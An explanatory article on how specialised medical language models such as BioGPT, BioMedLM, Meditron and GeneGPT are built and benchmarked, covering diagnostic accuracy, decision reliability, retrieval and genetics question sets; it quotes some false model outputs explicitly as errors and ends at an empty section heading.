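# Specialised medical language models: errors in diagnosis and clinical decisions, and how they are measured

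## What specialised medical models are and what is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates a probability for every possible next word from the words so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. ChatGPT runs on a model of this kind, as do the tools some doctors now use to check a dose or look up a guideline. General-purpose models learn from all kinds of text, including web pages, books and computer code. A specialised medical model is a language model whose own parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them) developers have trained on medical text, either for all of its training or as a further stage. They want it to answer medical questions better than a general-purpose model, with fewer wrong diagnoses and less bad advice. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the mistakes are counted.

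### Ways to specialise a model

Nearly all training starts with next-word prediction. The program reads a passage in small pieces, words or parts of words known as tokens, and at each point compares its probabilities with the token that really comes next. For a passage of T tokens the penalty is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

During training, the penalty for a token is about 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower this penalty. The model learns medical facts as a by-product. For example, to predict the word after "the antidote to paracetamol poisoning is", it has to encode acetylcysteine in its parameters somehow. But the penalty measures likeness to the training text, so a fluent false sentence can receive a fairly low penalty.

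The most thorough way to specialise a model in medicine is to train it from scratch on medical text alone. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) trained *BioMedLM*, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, this way. It went through 34.6 billion tokens from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, more than eight times. Training from scratch also lets developers choose how text is split into tokens. BioMedLM keeps "thrombin" whole, whereas the general-purpose model GPT-2 splits it into "th", "rom" and "bin", so whatever GPT-2 encodes about the clotting protein is spread across fragments shared with unrelated words. In a trial version with 125 million parameters, the medical vocabulary raised the score on one set of exam questions only slightly, from 33.05% to 34.98%.

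Continued pretraining takes less computation than training from scratch because it starts with an existing general-purpose model, the base model, and continues the next-word training on text from one field. Meditron is the standard example. In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) started with Meta's Llama 2 and assembled 48.1 billion tokens of research papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines, plus about 1% general text to keep the model from losing what it had already learned. Guidelines, which set out what doctors should do, supplied 107 million of the 46.7 billion tokens used for training, or about 0.2%, and hospital notes supplied none. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) point out that notes differ from papers in form, content, jargon and even grammar. A model can therefore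 be trained on a large amount of medical text that includes none of the kind doctors write about patients.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example questions paired with the answers they want. Google trained Med-PaLM 2 this way. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats Med-PaLM 2's examples, which medical experts wrote or checked, as the gold standard. But experts are expensive, and many later developers have had a stronger language model write the examples instead.

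Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of example answers. The model produces its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A second model scores HuatuoGPT-o1's attempts. AlphaMed's developers used a simpler method, rewarding the model for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions. This works, but the model then practises on the same format that researchers later use to test it.

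Unlike these methods, retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters. The system fetches documents or database records and adds them to the model's input before it answers. DrugGPT draws on drug databases and the biomedical literature, GeneGPT on genetics databases, and OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool (a product for clinicians that contains a language model), on medical sources. An editor can correct a database quickly, whereas correcting a parameter requires retraining. Developers also combine the methods, and Ren and colleagues list DrugGPT and Med-PaLM 2 under both fine-tuning and retrieval.

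### What the tests ask for

Medical questions require different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Some require a fact, such as which nerve supplies a particular muscle. Others describe a patient and require the diagnosis, the next test or the treatment. Choosing a test or treatment is harder than it looks because it involves a hidden first step. To choose a drug, for example, a model must first work out the disease, and if it gets each step right nine times in ten, it gets both right only about eight times in ten.

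It also matters whether a model gives the same advice when the same case is written differently. In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman with poor kidney function becomes short of breath eight days after a hip replacement and has a sharp pain when she breathes in. Given her notes, a model correctly diagnoses pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. It recommends a scan and a blood thinner at a dose that suits her kidneys. When another doctor enters the same case with the kidney result at the end of the note, the model gives the same diagnosis but recommends the full dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, which could make her bleed. When a colleague enters the case in shorthand, the model again gives the right diagnosis and recommends a scan, but it leaves out the blood thinner.

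Diagnostic accuracy is the share of cases in which the system names the correct diagnosis, either first or within a stated number of guesses. Here it is three out of three. Clinical decision reliability is the degree to which the advice stays correct, complete and stable when the same case is presented in another form, and here it is poor. The overdose is an error of commission, which means recommending something inappropriate. The missing blood thinner is an error of omission, which means failing to recommend something the patient needs.

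Researchers also build such pairs from real exam questions. *Green Shielding* (2026) includes two versions of a question about a 66-year-old man with fatigue and an enlarged spleen. One gives his vital signs, blood counts and the blood smear that reveals the disease, and the other leaves them out. Moving the kidney result changes nothing medically, so the advice should stay the same. Deleting the smear, however, removes the evidence, and it would be worrying if a model answered just as confidently without it.

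*A systematic review of the limitations of large language models* (Khosravi, Zamaninasab and colleagues, 2026) also separates inaccuracy from inconsistency. It covers 81 studies of health content, in which gaps in accuracy were the most common complaint. It lists eleven studies on inconsistency, where models sometimes gave different answers to identical questions.

### The exam-style benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Three benchmarks appear in almost every paper on medical models.

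*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA. Its 12,723 English questions are in the style of the United States medical licensing exam and come from real papers and mock tests, with 1,273 kept for testing. In a typical question, a 27-year-old man has had pain on passing urine for three days. He had unprotected sex on a recent holiday. His urine contains white blood cells, but nothing grows from it in the laboratory. The possible causes listed are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. The answer is chlamydia, which ordinary urine cultures miss. In a sample of 100 questions, 98 described a patient in this way. Guessing scores 25%, and the best system of 2020 scored 36.7%. That system searched textbooks first, and the search was its weak point. Two doctors checked the 25 paragraphs it returned for each of 100 questions, and found the full evidence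 for 24 questions and none for 68.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger than MedQA, with 193,155 questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests across 21 subjects. Its questions are also much shorter, averaging about 13 tokens against MedQA's 117. A question in this style would be "Lack of which vitamin causes scurvy?", with four options. The best model at the time scored 47%, while top candidates score about 90%. The mix of subjects is a little odd for studying diagnosis, since dentistry makes up 19.6% of the test questions and general medicine only 6.1%, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). Many papers, including BioMedLM's, report the score on the 4,183 development questions instead of the test questions, so two MedMCQA scores may come from different sets of questions.

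*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a model understands research. Each item comes from a paper whose title is a question. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and has to answer yes, no or maybe. One title question is whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce irregular heartbeat afterwards. According to the abstract, it occurred in 16% of patients who took statins and 33% of those who didn't. Experts labelled 1,000 items, of which 500 form the test set. Some researchers use a variant, described in *SEMA-RAG* (2026), that withholds the abstract, so the system has to find the evidence itself. This variant tests retrieval, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the standard test.

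Raw scores are also hard to compare across benchmarks because the baselines differ. Random guessing scores 25% on MedQA, while always answering "yes" scores 55.2% on PubMedQA, where a single human annotator scored 78.0%. A score of 70% is therefore 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on MedQA, (70 − 25) / 75, but only 33% of the way from always answering "yes" to a perfect score on PubMedQA, (70 − 55.2) / 44.8.

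The exams have also become easy for models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, many of them small, which averaged 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. They describe the older exam suites as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. At that level, a fair share of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions. Ren and colleagues, for example, found MedQA questions that refer to a missing picture.

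### From exam to trial

The writer of an exam question has already done much of a doctor's work by picking out the relevant findings, leaving out the rest and listing the right answer among four options. Other tests leave progressively more of this work to the model.

In tests based on written cases, the model reads a patient's story, usually from a published case report, and has to give the diagnosis in its own words instead of choosing from a list. MedR-Bench, one of the sets that Ren and colleagues describe, has 1,453 such cases, and the model must also say which examinations to order and how to treat the patient. The cases are still neatly organised, because their writers already knew the outcome.

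Hospital records are messier than exam questions. Ren and colleagues built a test, MR-Bench, from 1,000 real admissions, in which the model chooses the missing medication or the right procedures from eight options. A discharge summary often contains the final diagnosis, so they had to be careful not to leak answers to the model. GPT-5, the best of the models they tried, reached 64.1%. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, had scored 59.7% on MedQA, compared with 46.2% for its base model, but on MR-Bench it scored 26.9% and the base model 37.1%. That reversal is the best argument I know of for testing models on more than exams, although MR-Bench's answer key is whatever the hospital did, and another treatment might have been just as good.

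Panels of physicians can score a model's replies for correctness, completeness and possible harm, and they can accept any sound answer. Doctors disagree, so careful studies also report inter-rater agreement, the extent to which independent raters give the same answer the same score. Physician ratings are also slow and expensive, so many researchers now use an LLM judge, a second language model that does the grading. LLM judges can disagree too. Ren and colleagues used two versions of one company's model to grade the same set of answers to HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written marking criteria. The score was 0.247 with GPT-4.1 as judge and 0.420 with GPT-4.1-mini.

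A judge may also reward how an answer sounds rather than whether it is correct. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) followed eight models through continued pretraining on German medical text. The judge's preference for the new answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. Only six models allowed a direct comparison (p = 0.06), so this is only a tendency. It does fit with the finer scores, in which clarity and helpfulness levelled off early while factuality kept rising.

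Randomised trials are the form of testing closest to practice. Researchers randomly assign doctors or patients to work with or without the system, so that any difference between the groups comes from the system or from chance, and then compare the results. AMIE, Google's system for diagnostic conversation, has been tested in randomised, double-blind studies with specialist clinicians, though the patients were simulated. Meditron's developers advised against using their model in medicine without further testing, specifically including randomised trials in real practice.

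### Reading a score

Suppose that a model reads the notes of 400 invented patients with sudden breathlessness, 40 of whom have a pulmonary embolism.

| | Embolism | No embolism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says embolism | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Model says no embolism | 10 | 340 | 350 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (30 + 340) / 400, or 92.5%. A model that answered "no embolism" for every patient would still score 90%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with an embolism whom the model detects, here 30 / 40, or 75%; the other ten go home with an undetected clot. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 30 / 50, or 60%. A more cautious model would raise the alarm more often, which tends to increase sensitivity but reduce precision. Which measure matters more depends on how much harm a missed case does compared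 with an unnecessary scan.

Another 400 patients would give slightly different figures. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. For a proportion p out of n cases, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a range of 89.9% to 95.1% for the accuracy above. The sensitivity is based on only 40 patients, so its range is 62% to 88%, which is too wide to show whether the tool is useful or dangerous. A score of 78% has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points either way on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, and about 3.6 on PubMedQA's 500.

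Comparing two models on the same test requires a slightly different calculation, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Jeong and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, then calculated the difference between the two models' scores. They repeated this many times and counted how often the difference changed sign. They also reviewed the evidence for claimed improvements in nine earlier families of medical models and found that none of the developers had tested whether the improvement could be due to chance.

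## BioGPT and GeneGPT: how they work and where they fail

BioGPT and GeneGPT have similar names but work very differently. Microsoft's BioGPT is a small specialised medical model trained only on the abstracts of biomedical papers. GeneGPT is a set of instructions and a short program that let a general-purpose model search the genetics databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). It involves no medical training. Researchers have tested both on the same genetics questions, which gives an early comparison between storing facts in a model's parameters and looking them up when needed. There is very little evidence from patients for either system.

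### How BioGPT works

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *BioGPT*, used the design of GPT-2 in its medium size. Text passes through a stack of layers, and in each layer a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. For every token the layer calculates three lists of numbers, the query (Q), key (K) and value (V), and combines them as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

The product QKᵀ measures how well the current token's query matches the key of each earlier token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists, keeps the results from growing too large, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. In "she stopped warfarin because it caused bleeding", a large weight on "warfarin" at the word "it" carries information about the drug forward to where the model must predict "bleeding". BioGPT has 24 layers,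 each doing 16 of these calculations in parallel, and 347 million parameters in total. BioMedLM is nearly eight times as large.

Luo and colleagues trained BioGPT from scratch on the titles and abstracts of 15 million PubMed items from before 2021. Like BioMedLM, it has its own medical vocabulary, which in BioGPT's case contains 42,384 word pieces. Training ran for 200,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or roughly 105 billion tokens in total. The training text contained no full articles, textbooks or patient notes.

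BioGPT's developers then fine-tuned the model separately for each task, writing the desired answers as ordinary sentences so that it could keep predicting the next word. For a paper about a painkiller, the target might be "the relation between dextropropoxyphene and mu-type opioid receptor is inhibitor". A simple program turns the sentence back into a database entry. On one task, the model scored about one point higher with this format than with one that used special symbols.

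| Test | What the model must do | GPT-2 medium | BioGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | Find linked chemicals and diseases in a text | 37.39 | 44.98 |
| KD-DTI | Find drugs and the proteins they act on | 28.45 | 38.42 |
| DDI | Find interactions between drugs | 24.68 | 40.76 |
| HoC | Sort cancer abstracts by topic | 81.84 | 85.12 |
| PubMedQA | Answer yes, no or maybe from an abstract | – | 78.2 |

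The PubMedQA figure is accuracy. The others are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On BC5CDR, BioGPT extracted chemical–disease links with a precision of 49.44% and a recall of 41.28%, so about half of the links it listed were wrong and it missed nearly six in ten of the real ones. This was better than every earlier system in the comparison, but a list of side effects compiled this way would still need checking.

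BioGPT's PubMedQA score attracted the most attention because it was within 0.2 points of the human annotator's 78.0%, a meaningless difference on a test of this size. Futurism reported that Microsoft had announced on Twitter that BioGPT had "achieved human parity", probably because of this result. Matching a person is impressive for so small a model, but the test measures reading comprehension, since the abstract supplies the evidence. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on PubMedQA's large additional sets of questions without expert labels. BioGPT-Large, a version with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 81.0% but was slightly worse than the small model at classifying cancer abstracts.

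### False statements in BioGPT's output

Luo and colleagues did not score the text BioGPT writes when it continues a prompt freely. They printed samples next to GPT-2's and argued, correctly, that BioGPT's were more fluent and specific, but several of BioGPT's samples are false. Given the name apricitabine, an experimental HIV drug, BioGPT described a leukaemia treatment approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Given BIIB-021, a cancer compound, it described an anti-inflammatory drug. GPT-2 treated BIIB-021 as the name of a PDF file, an error unlikely to mislead anyone.

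The samples about COVID-19 have the same fault. One gives "more than 800,000" as both the number of confirmed cases and the number of deaths. Another describes experiments with the Omicron variant in mice and ferrets, although Omicron appeared in late 2021 and the training text ended before 2021. The most serious error follows the prompt "The drug that can treat COVID-19 is". BioGPT completed it with hydroxychloroquine and added that the FDA had approved the drug in March 2020 and the European Medicines Agency in April and again in May. The FDA had issued only an emergency authorisation, which it cancelled in June 2020, and the European agency never approved the drug for COVID-19.

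Luo and colleagues presented the hydroxychloroquine answer as a success, noting that MedlinePlus, a US government health site, mentions the drug. Futurism's journalists found a warning on the MedlinePlus page that hydroxychloroquine was unlikely to work and could disturb the heartbeat. Hoifung Poon, one of BioGPT's developers, replied that the training papers predated most studies of effective treatments. That partly explains the answer, but papers from 2020 had already reported the drug's failure. Training a model to continue text does not give those later papers more weight than the many early, hopeful ones about hydroxychloroquine.

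In March 2023 Futurism also published its own tests. Asked about ghosts, BioGPT cited invented data giving an average of 1.4 ghosts per hospital. More worryingly, it said in another answer that vaccines were a possible cause of autism. When Futurism reworded the question slightly, BioGPT said they were not, but falsely added that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been withdrawn from the US market over autism concerns. In response to a third wording, it falsely claimed that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recently reported a possible link.

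Journalists looking for striking failures chose these prompts and didn't say how many they tried, so the article gives no error rate, but it shows that small changes in wording could reverse a medical answer. The developers' own samples, which they chose to show the model at its best, contain the same kind of made-up information. Microsoft told Futurism that BioGPT was for mining the research literature and not "a consumer-facing diagnostic tool".

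No published study appears to have tested whether BioGPT can name a patient's disease. The closest is *Extracting structured data from unstructured breast imaging reports with transformer-based models* (2026), in which BioGPT filled in 19 fields from radiologists' reports. It was slightly more accurate overall than the next best model (p = 0.012). It correctly identified the BI-RADS category, the standard grade of how suspicious a breast scan looks, in 63 of 64 reports (98.44%). This is useful clerical work, and a model from 2022 does it well, but it doesn't test diagnosis because the radiologists had already assessed the scans and recorded their judgements in the reports.

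### BioMedLM's answers

BioMedLM was also trained only on PubMed, but on full articles as well as abstracts. Bolton and colleagues compared it with GPT-Neo, a general-purpose model of the same size and similar design, fine-tuning both for the same tests. BioMedLM scored 50.3% on MedQA against GPT-Neo's 37.7%, and 74.4% on PubMedQA against 66.1%, so medical training text helped considerably at this size. Further training on MedMCQA's exam questions raised BioMedLM's MedQA score to 54.7%, compared with 81.4% for GPT-4.

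To test BioMedLM on exam questions, Bolton and colleagues attached each option in turn to the question, ran the text through the model, and trained a small additional component to score the result. The option with the highest score counted as the answer. This gained several points over letting the model generate an answer, but the exam score therefore applies to a system that ranks options, and a doctor couldn't consult such a system. They say the base version isn't suited to answering questions, because it learned to reproduce the text of papers.

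To get written answers, they fine-tuned it on health questions and answers from web pages and Wikipedia. They judged the results generally accurate, but found that the model invented numbers. For example, it generated a figure of about 1 in 10 for people in the United States who lack vitamin D, but their own check gave 35%. Its advice on unblocking ears contains an error of omission. It lists rather drastic treatments, including steroid or antibiotic drops, surgically inserted tubes and an operation, but leaves out softening or removing earwax, the most common remedy. They published only a handful of such answers and left a formal evaluation for later.

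### How GeneGPT answers a question

In *GeneGPT*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that a language model has no built-in way to consult a source. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code and text, without changing its parameters. They chose it because it wrote web requests well and could take in 8,000 tokens, more than the other models then available.

Everything GeneGPT adds is in the prompt, the text that Codex receives before it starts writing. The prompt begins with a one-sentence instruction to use NCBI's services, followed by two passages of documentation. One explains how to search NCBI's databases, and the other covers BLAST, a program that finds where a stretch of DNA occurs in known genomes. Four worked examples come next, and the new question comes last.

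One worked example concerns LMP10, an unofficial name for a human gene. The question is what the gene's official symbol is.

1. Codex continues the text after the question with a web request that searches the gene database for "LMP10", and then an arrow.
2. The arrow is a signal to the surrounding program, which interrupts Codex, takes the last web request out of the text and sends it to NCBI.
3. NCBI returns three record numbers, 5699, 8138 and 19171. The program pastes them into the text and Codex resumes.
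4. Codex writes a second request, this time for the contents of the three records, with another arrow. The program again sends it and pastes in the reply.
5. Record 19171 is a mouse gene, Psmb10. Record 5699 is the human gene PSMB10, with LMP10 among its other names. Record 8138 is an old entry that NCBI has replaced with 5699.
6. Codex writes "Answer: PSMB10" and a blank line. The blank line tells the program to stop and extract the answer.

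Jin and colleagues wrote this example by hand. For a new gene, Codex has to write valid requests itself and read the replies correctly, which in this example means choosing the human gene over the mouse one. It doesn't need to have the gene's symbol stored in its parameters.

The worked examples in GeneGPT's prompt mattered far more than the documentation. GeneGPT failed every task when the prompt contained only a documentation passage, but with only the LMP10 example it did about as well as with the full prompt on everything except locating DNA sequences. A "slim" version with two examples, LMP10 and one for BLAST, averaged 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the full prompt.

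These averages come from GeneTuring, a set of genetics questions that Wenpin Hou and Zhicheng Ji released in 2023. Jin and colleagues used nine of its twelve tasks, with 50 questions each. Some of the questions are about SNPs, places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single DNA letter. "New Bing" was Microsoft's search engine combined with a language model.

| Tasks | BioGPT | BioMedLM | ChatGPT | New Bing | GeneGPT (slim) |
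|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene names (2) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Locations and SNPs (3) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Gene function (2) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Locating DNA sequences (2) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Average of all nine | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The two specialised medical models, BioGPT and BioMedLM, did worse than ChatGPT, which had no special medical training. On the task of identifying whether a given gene codes for a protein, BioGPT scored 0.18 and BioMedLM 0.37. Random guessing would score about 0.5, which suggests that much of their output wasn't an answer. New Bing did best on gene function, probably because many web pages describe what genes do. It scored close to zero on SNPs and DNA sequences, which search engines don't index.

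The comparison isn't entirely even. GeneGPT had worked examples, two of them from the benchmark itself, and the other systems had none. But Jin and colleagues mostly required GeneGPT's answers to match the key exactly, while Hou and Ji had graded the other systems by hand and more leniently. Neither difference comes close to explaining a gap between 0.08 and 0.83.

### GeneGPT's five types of error

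Many real questions need several lookups in a row, so Jin and colleagues also wrote GeneHop, a set of 150 such questions. To locate the gene behind an inherited form of cleft palate, for instance, GeneGPT looked up the disease, then the gene linked to it, then the gene's position on the X chromosome. This took four requests, although no example in the prompt used more than two. GeneGPT averaged 0.50 on GeneHop, against 0.24 for New Bing. Jin and colleagues then sorted every error on both sets by hand.

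| Type of error | GeneTuring | GeneHop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong database or tool, or none | 15 | 4 |
| Right tool, wrong input | 1 | 37 |
| Answer in the reply, but GeneGPT didn't extract it | 10 | 38 |
| Correct request, but no answer in the reply | 27 | 5 |
| Other | 48 | 1 |

GeneGPT used the wrong database only for questions about diseases, for example by searching the gene database instead of OMIM, the catalogue of inherited diseases. A typical wrong input was a name where the service requires a record number. Correct requests that returned no answer were mostly about gene locations, and a better prompt couldn't have fixed them because the information wasn't there.

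The third type of error matters most for medicine. In 48 of the 186 errors, Codex had the correct information in its input, but the final answer was still wrong or missing. Most occurred when GeneGPT had to pick out a gene's function from a long record. A clinical AI tool can fail in the same way after retrieving the right guideline, and citing that guideline would make the wrong answer look well supported.

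Of the 48 errors under "other", 42 came from one task, locating a DNA sequence in the human genome. Jin and colleagues gave half credit for the right chromosome with the wrong position, and GeneGPT's score of 0.44 matches one fully correct answer and 42 half-correct ones out of 50. The question didn't specify a version of the reference genome, and positions shift between versions. Many of the answers counted as errors may therefore have been correct for a different version.

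### The larger GeneTuring test

Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, expanded the test to 16 modules of 100 questions each. They collected three answers to each of the 1,600 questions from ten systems and scored all 48,000 by hand. They used four measures:

- Understanding is the share of questions to which the system gave a relevant reply.
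- Hallucination is the share of understood questions with an entirely wrong answer.
- Incapacity awareness is the share of understood questions where the system admitted that it couldn't answer.
- Accuracy is the share of all questions with a correct or partly correct answer.

Suppose a system misunderstands 10 of 100 questions, reports that it cannot answer 20, answers 40 correctly and gets 30 entirely wrong. Its understanding is 90%, its hallucination rate 30 / 90 or 33%, its incapacity awareness 20 / 90 or 22%, and its accuracy 40%. The overall score counts an entirely wrong answer as −1 and a misunderstood or unanswered question as 0, so it is (40 − 30) / 100, or 0.10.

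With this penalty, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is more than one half. Most exam-style benchmarks have no such penalty, so a guess never lowers the score, but in a clinic a confident wrong answer can be far worse than none. Oddly, the rule does not penalise a system too weak to understand a question.

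BioGPT and BioMedLM often failed at this first step, even though Shang and colleagues had rewritten the questions as unfinished sentences to suit them. For example, "What is the official gene symbol of LMP10?" became "The official gene symbol of gene LMP10 is". BioGPT, BioMedLM and GPT-3.5 were the three worst systems overall.

Web access made the clearest difference in gene name conversion, where the system has to turn a long catalogue number into the gene's usual symbol. GPT-4o gave wrong answers 99% of the time without web access and was 99% accurate with it. But web access made almost no difference on two SNP tasks, probably because few web pages mention any particular SNP.

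GeneGPT with its full prompt scored 91% on finding which chromosome a human DNA sequence comes from, while most other systems scored near zero. Unlike in the earlier task, the answer didn't need the position within the chromosome, which fits the explanation of the earlier 0.44. But GeneGPT scored 0% on translating a gene's DNA into the chain of amino acids it codes for. Translation uses a fixed table that assigns an amino acid or a stop signal to each group of three DNA letters, so it needs no database. The prompt contained nothing about translation, so GeneGPT had to produce the whole chain token by token, and any error made the answer wrong.

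Shang and colleagues ran GeneGPT on GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Codex. GeneGPT had a perfect score on gene name conversion in 2023, but in the new test only GPT-4o with web access was highly accurate on that task. The two tests use different questions, so the change of model may not fully explain the drop. Still, a result for one combination of prompt and model may not hold for another.

They also built SeqSnap, which connects GPT-4o to the same NCBI services. It had the best overall score, with 92% on locating human DNA and 100% on fetching a sequence from its coordinates. Yet it scored 0 on gene name conversion, according to a later comparison in *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026). SeqSnap first sorts each question into a category and then calls the matching service. The description of its design mentions routes for DNA sequences and SNPs but none for gene names, so it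 probably answered those questions from GPT-4o's parameters.

GeneTuring consists largely of lookup questions. Most have a single answer that a trained person could find in a public database within minutes, and none describes a patient. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system can diagnose a child from the child's signs and genes. Other tests measure that ability.

### Newer models on gene questions

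Newer models still get most of these questions wrong without help. Abdelsalam and colleagues gave the 1,600 questions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best unaided, with 253 correct answers (15.8%). The team's own system, GeneGenie, plans and runs the lookups, then has the model write up the results. With GeneGenie, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1,158 correctly (72.4%), and even the weakest of the six answered 952 correctly.

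Answers had to match the key exactly, so a correct gene symbol inside a full sentence could be marked wrong, which especially lowered the unaided scores. But two LLM judges, which could accept other wordings, also rated the answers more than 4 points higher out of 10 with GeneGenie. Every model scored above 99% on amino acid translation, where GeneGPT had scored 0%, because GeneGenie uses an ordinary program for this task. But the median score for deciding whether a gene codes for a protein was 8%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Abdelsalam and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous database entries and poor instructions.

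Retrieval can also make up for a model's smaller size. Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, connected GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to more than sixty biomedical sources. They asked 798 questions about which gene matters most in how a drug treats a disease. Retrieval raised accuracy from 69.8% to 78.6% for GPT-4o and from 51% to 75.8% for GPT-4o mini, so the small model with retrieval beat the large one without it. The drugs and diseases in the questions already carried database labels, which makes retrieval easier than with a doctor's free text. Retrieval hardly changed overall accuracy on 842 questions that required naming a drug.

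Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, tested 27 models without tools on 2,710 questions, sampled from more than 540,000 generated from gene databases. GPT-5 scored highest, with 61.92 out of 100, though newer models have appeared since. The score averages several measures, so it isn't the percentage of questions answered correctly. The five specialised medical models scored between 27.65 and 41.32. Huang and colleagues suggest that papers and clinical notes contain little of the detailed information that gene databases hold.

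The best of the five was MedGemma-27B, a larger relative of the MedGemma-4B model that did poorly on hospital records. Its base model, Gemma 3 27B, scored about 3 points higher on the seven question types that both completed, averaging 47.75 against MedGemma's 44.9. The gap in their overall scores is about 6 points because MedGemma's average includes an eighth, hard question type, on which it scored only 16.26 and the base model has no result. The medical version was better on some types, including gene synonyms, and worse on others, such as full gene names.

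In SciHorizon-Gene, models did much worse on genes that few papers mention, many of which have only a provisional code for a name. Some questions had no valid answer in the databases, and the correct response was "no right answer". Larger and newer models chose this response more often, but most models did so less reliably when asked about a gene's chromosome than about its synonyms. When a question had several correct answers, the models usually gave only some of them, so recall was lower than precision.

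Huang and colleagues also tried adding PubMed abstracts about the gene to the question, but this didn't reliably help. With the abstracts, models asked to list a gene's functions in standard database terms gave fewer valid terms and more unsupported ones. GeneGPT's records give a gene's symbol or position directly, whereas an abstract describes one study, and the model still has to work out which standard term applies. Part of the apparent harm comes from the scoring, though. With abstracts, GPT-4o's summary of a gene called SHOC2 grew from 51 to 137 words and gained accurate details about how the protein works and its possible role in cancer treatment. Its score fell because the three-sentence reference summary didn't include those details.

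## Diagnosing rare genetic diseases

Each question put to GeneGPT had its answer in a single database record, but a patient with an undiagnosed disease has a set of signs, many of which fit dozens of diseases. A disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. More than 7,000 diseases are this rare, about 80% of them genetic, and patients often wait over five years for a diagnosis, according to *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

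### From signs to a ranked list

Programs that diagnose rare genetic diseases usually take a list of the patient's signs, described with terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities, such as "recurrent respiratory infections". The vocabulary is a hierarchy, with specific terms below general ones, so a program can count a partial match when a patient's sign is close to one the disease is known to cause. The program then produces a list of diseases or genes, with the most likely first.

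Sometimes the input also includes the patient's exome, the parts of the DNA that code for proteins. The exome contains thousands of variants, places where the patient's DNA differs from the reference. Hundreds can remain after a program discards the common and harmless ones. Exomiser, made by the Monarch Initiative research group, scores the remaining variants by how rare they are, how likely they are to damage the protein, and how well the patient's signs match what researchers know about the gene from people and animals.

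Using a patient's clinical signs can greatly improve the ranking of genetic variants. In *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization*, Exomiser ranked the responsible variant first for 74% of 134 patients with rare retinal diseases when it used their signs, and for 3% when it did not.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of patients for whom the right answer comes first, and top-10 accuracy the share for whom it is among the first ten. Many papers call these Recall@1 and Recall@10. Mean reciprocal rank also gives partial credit for a lower place. For N patients it is

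MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/rank

where a missing answer counts as 0. Suppose two programs each list ten diseases for three invented patients.

| Patient's disease | Rank in program A | Rank in program B |
|---|---|---|
| Marfan syndrome | 1 | 2 |
| Kabuki syndrome | 4 | 3 |
| CTCF-related disorder | not listed | 5 |
| **Top-1 accuracy** | 33% | 0% |
| **Top-10 accuracy** | 67% | 100% |
| **Mean reciprocal rank** | 0.42 | 0.34 |

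Program A's mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42, and program B's is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5) / 3, or about 0.34. Program A scores higher on two of the three measures, but program B would be more useful to a doctor who can test for all ten diseases.

### Early tests of language models

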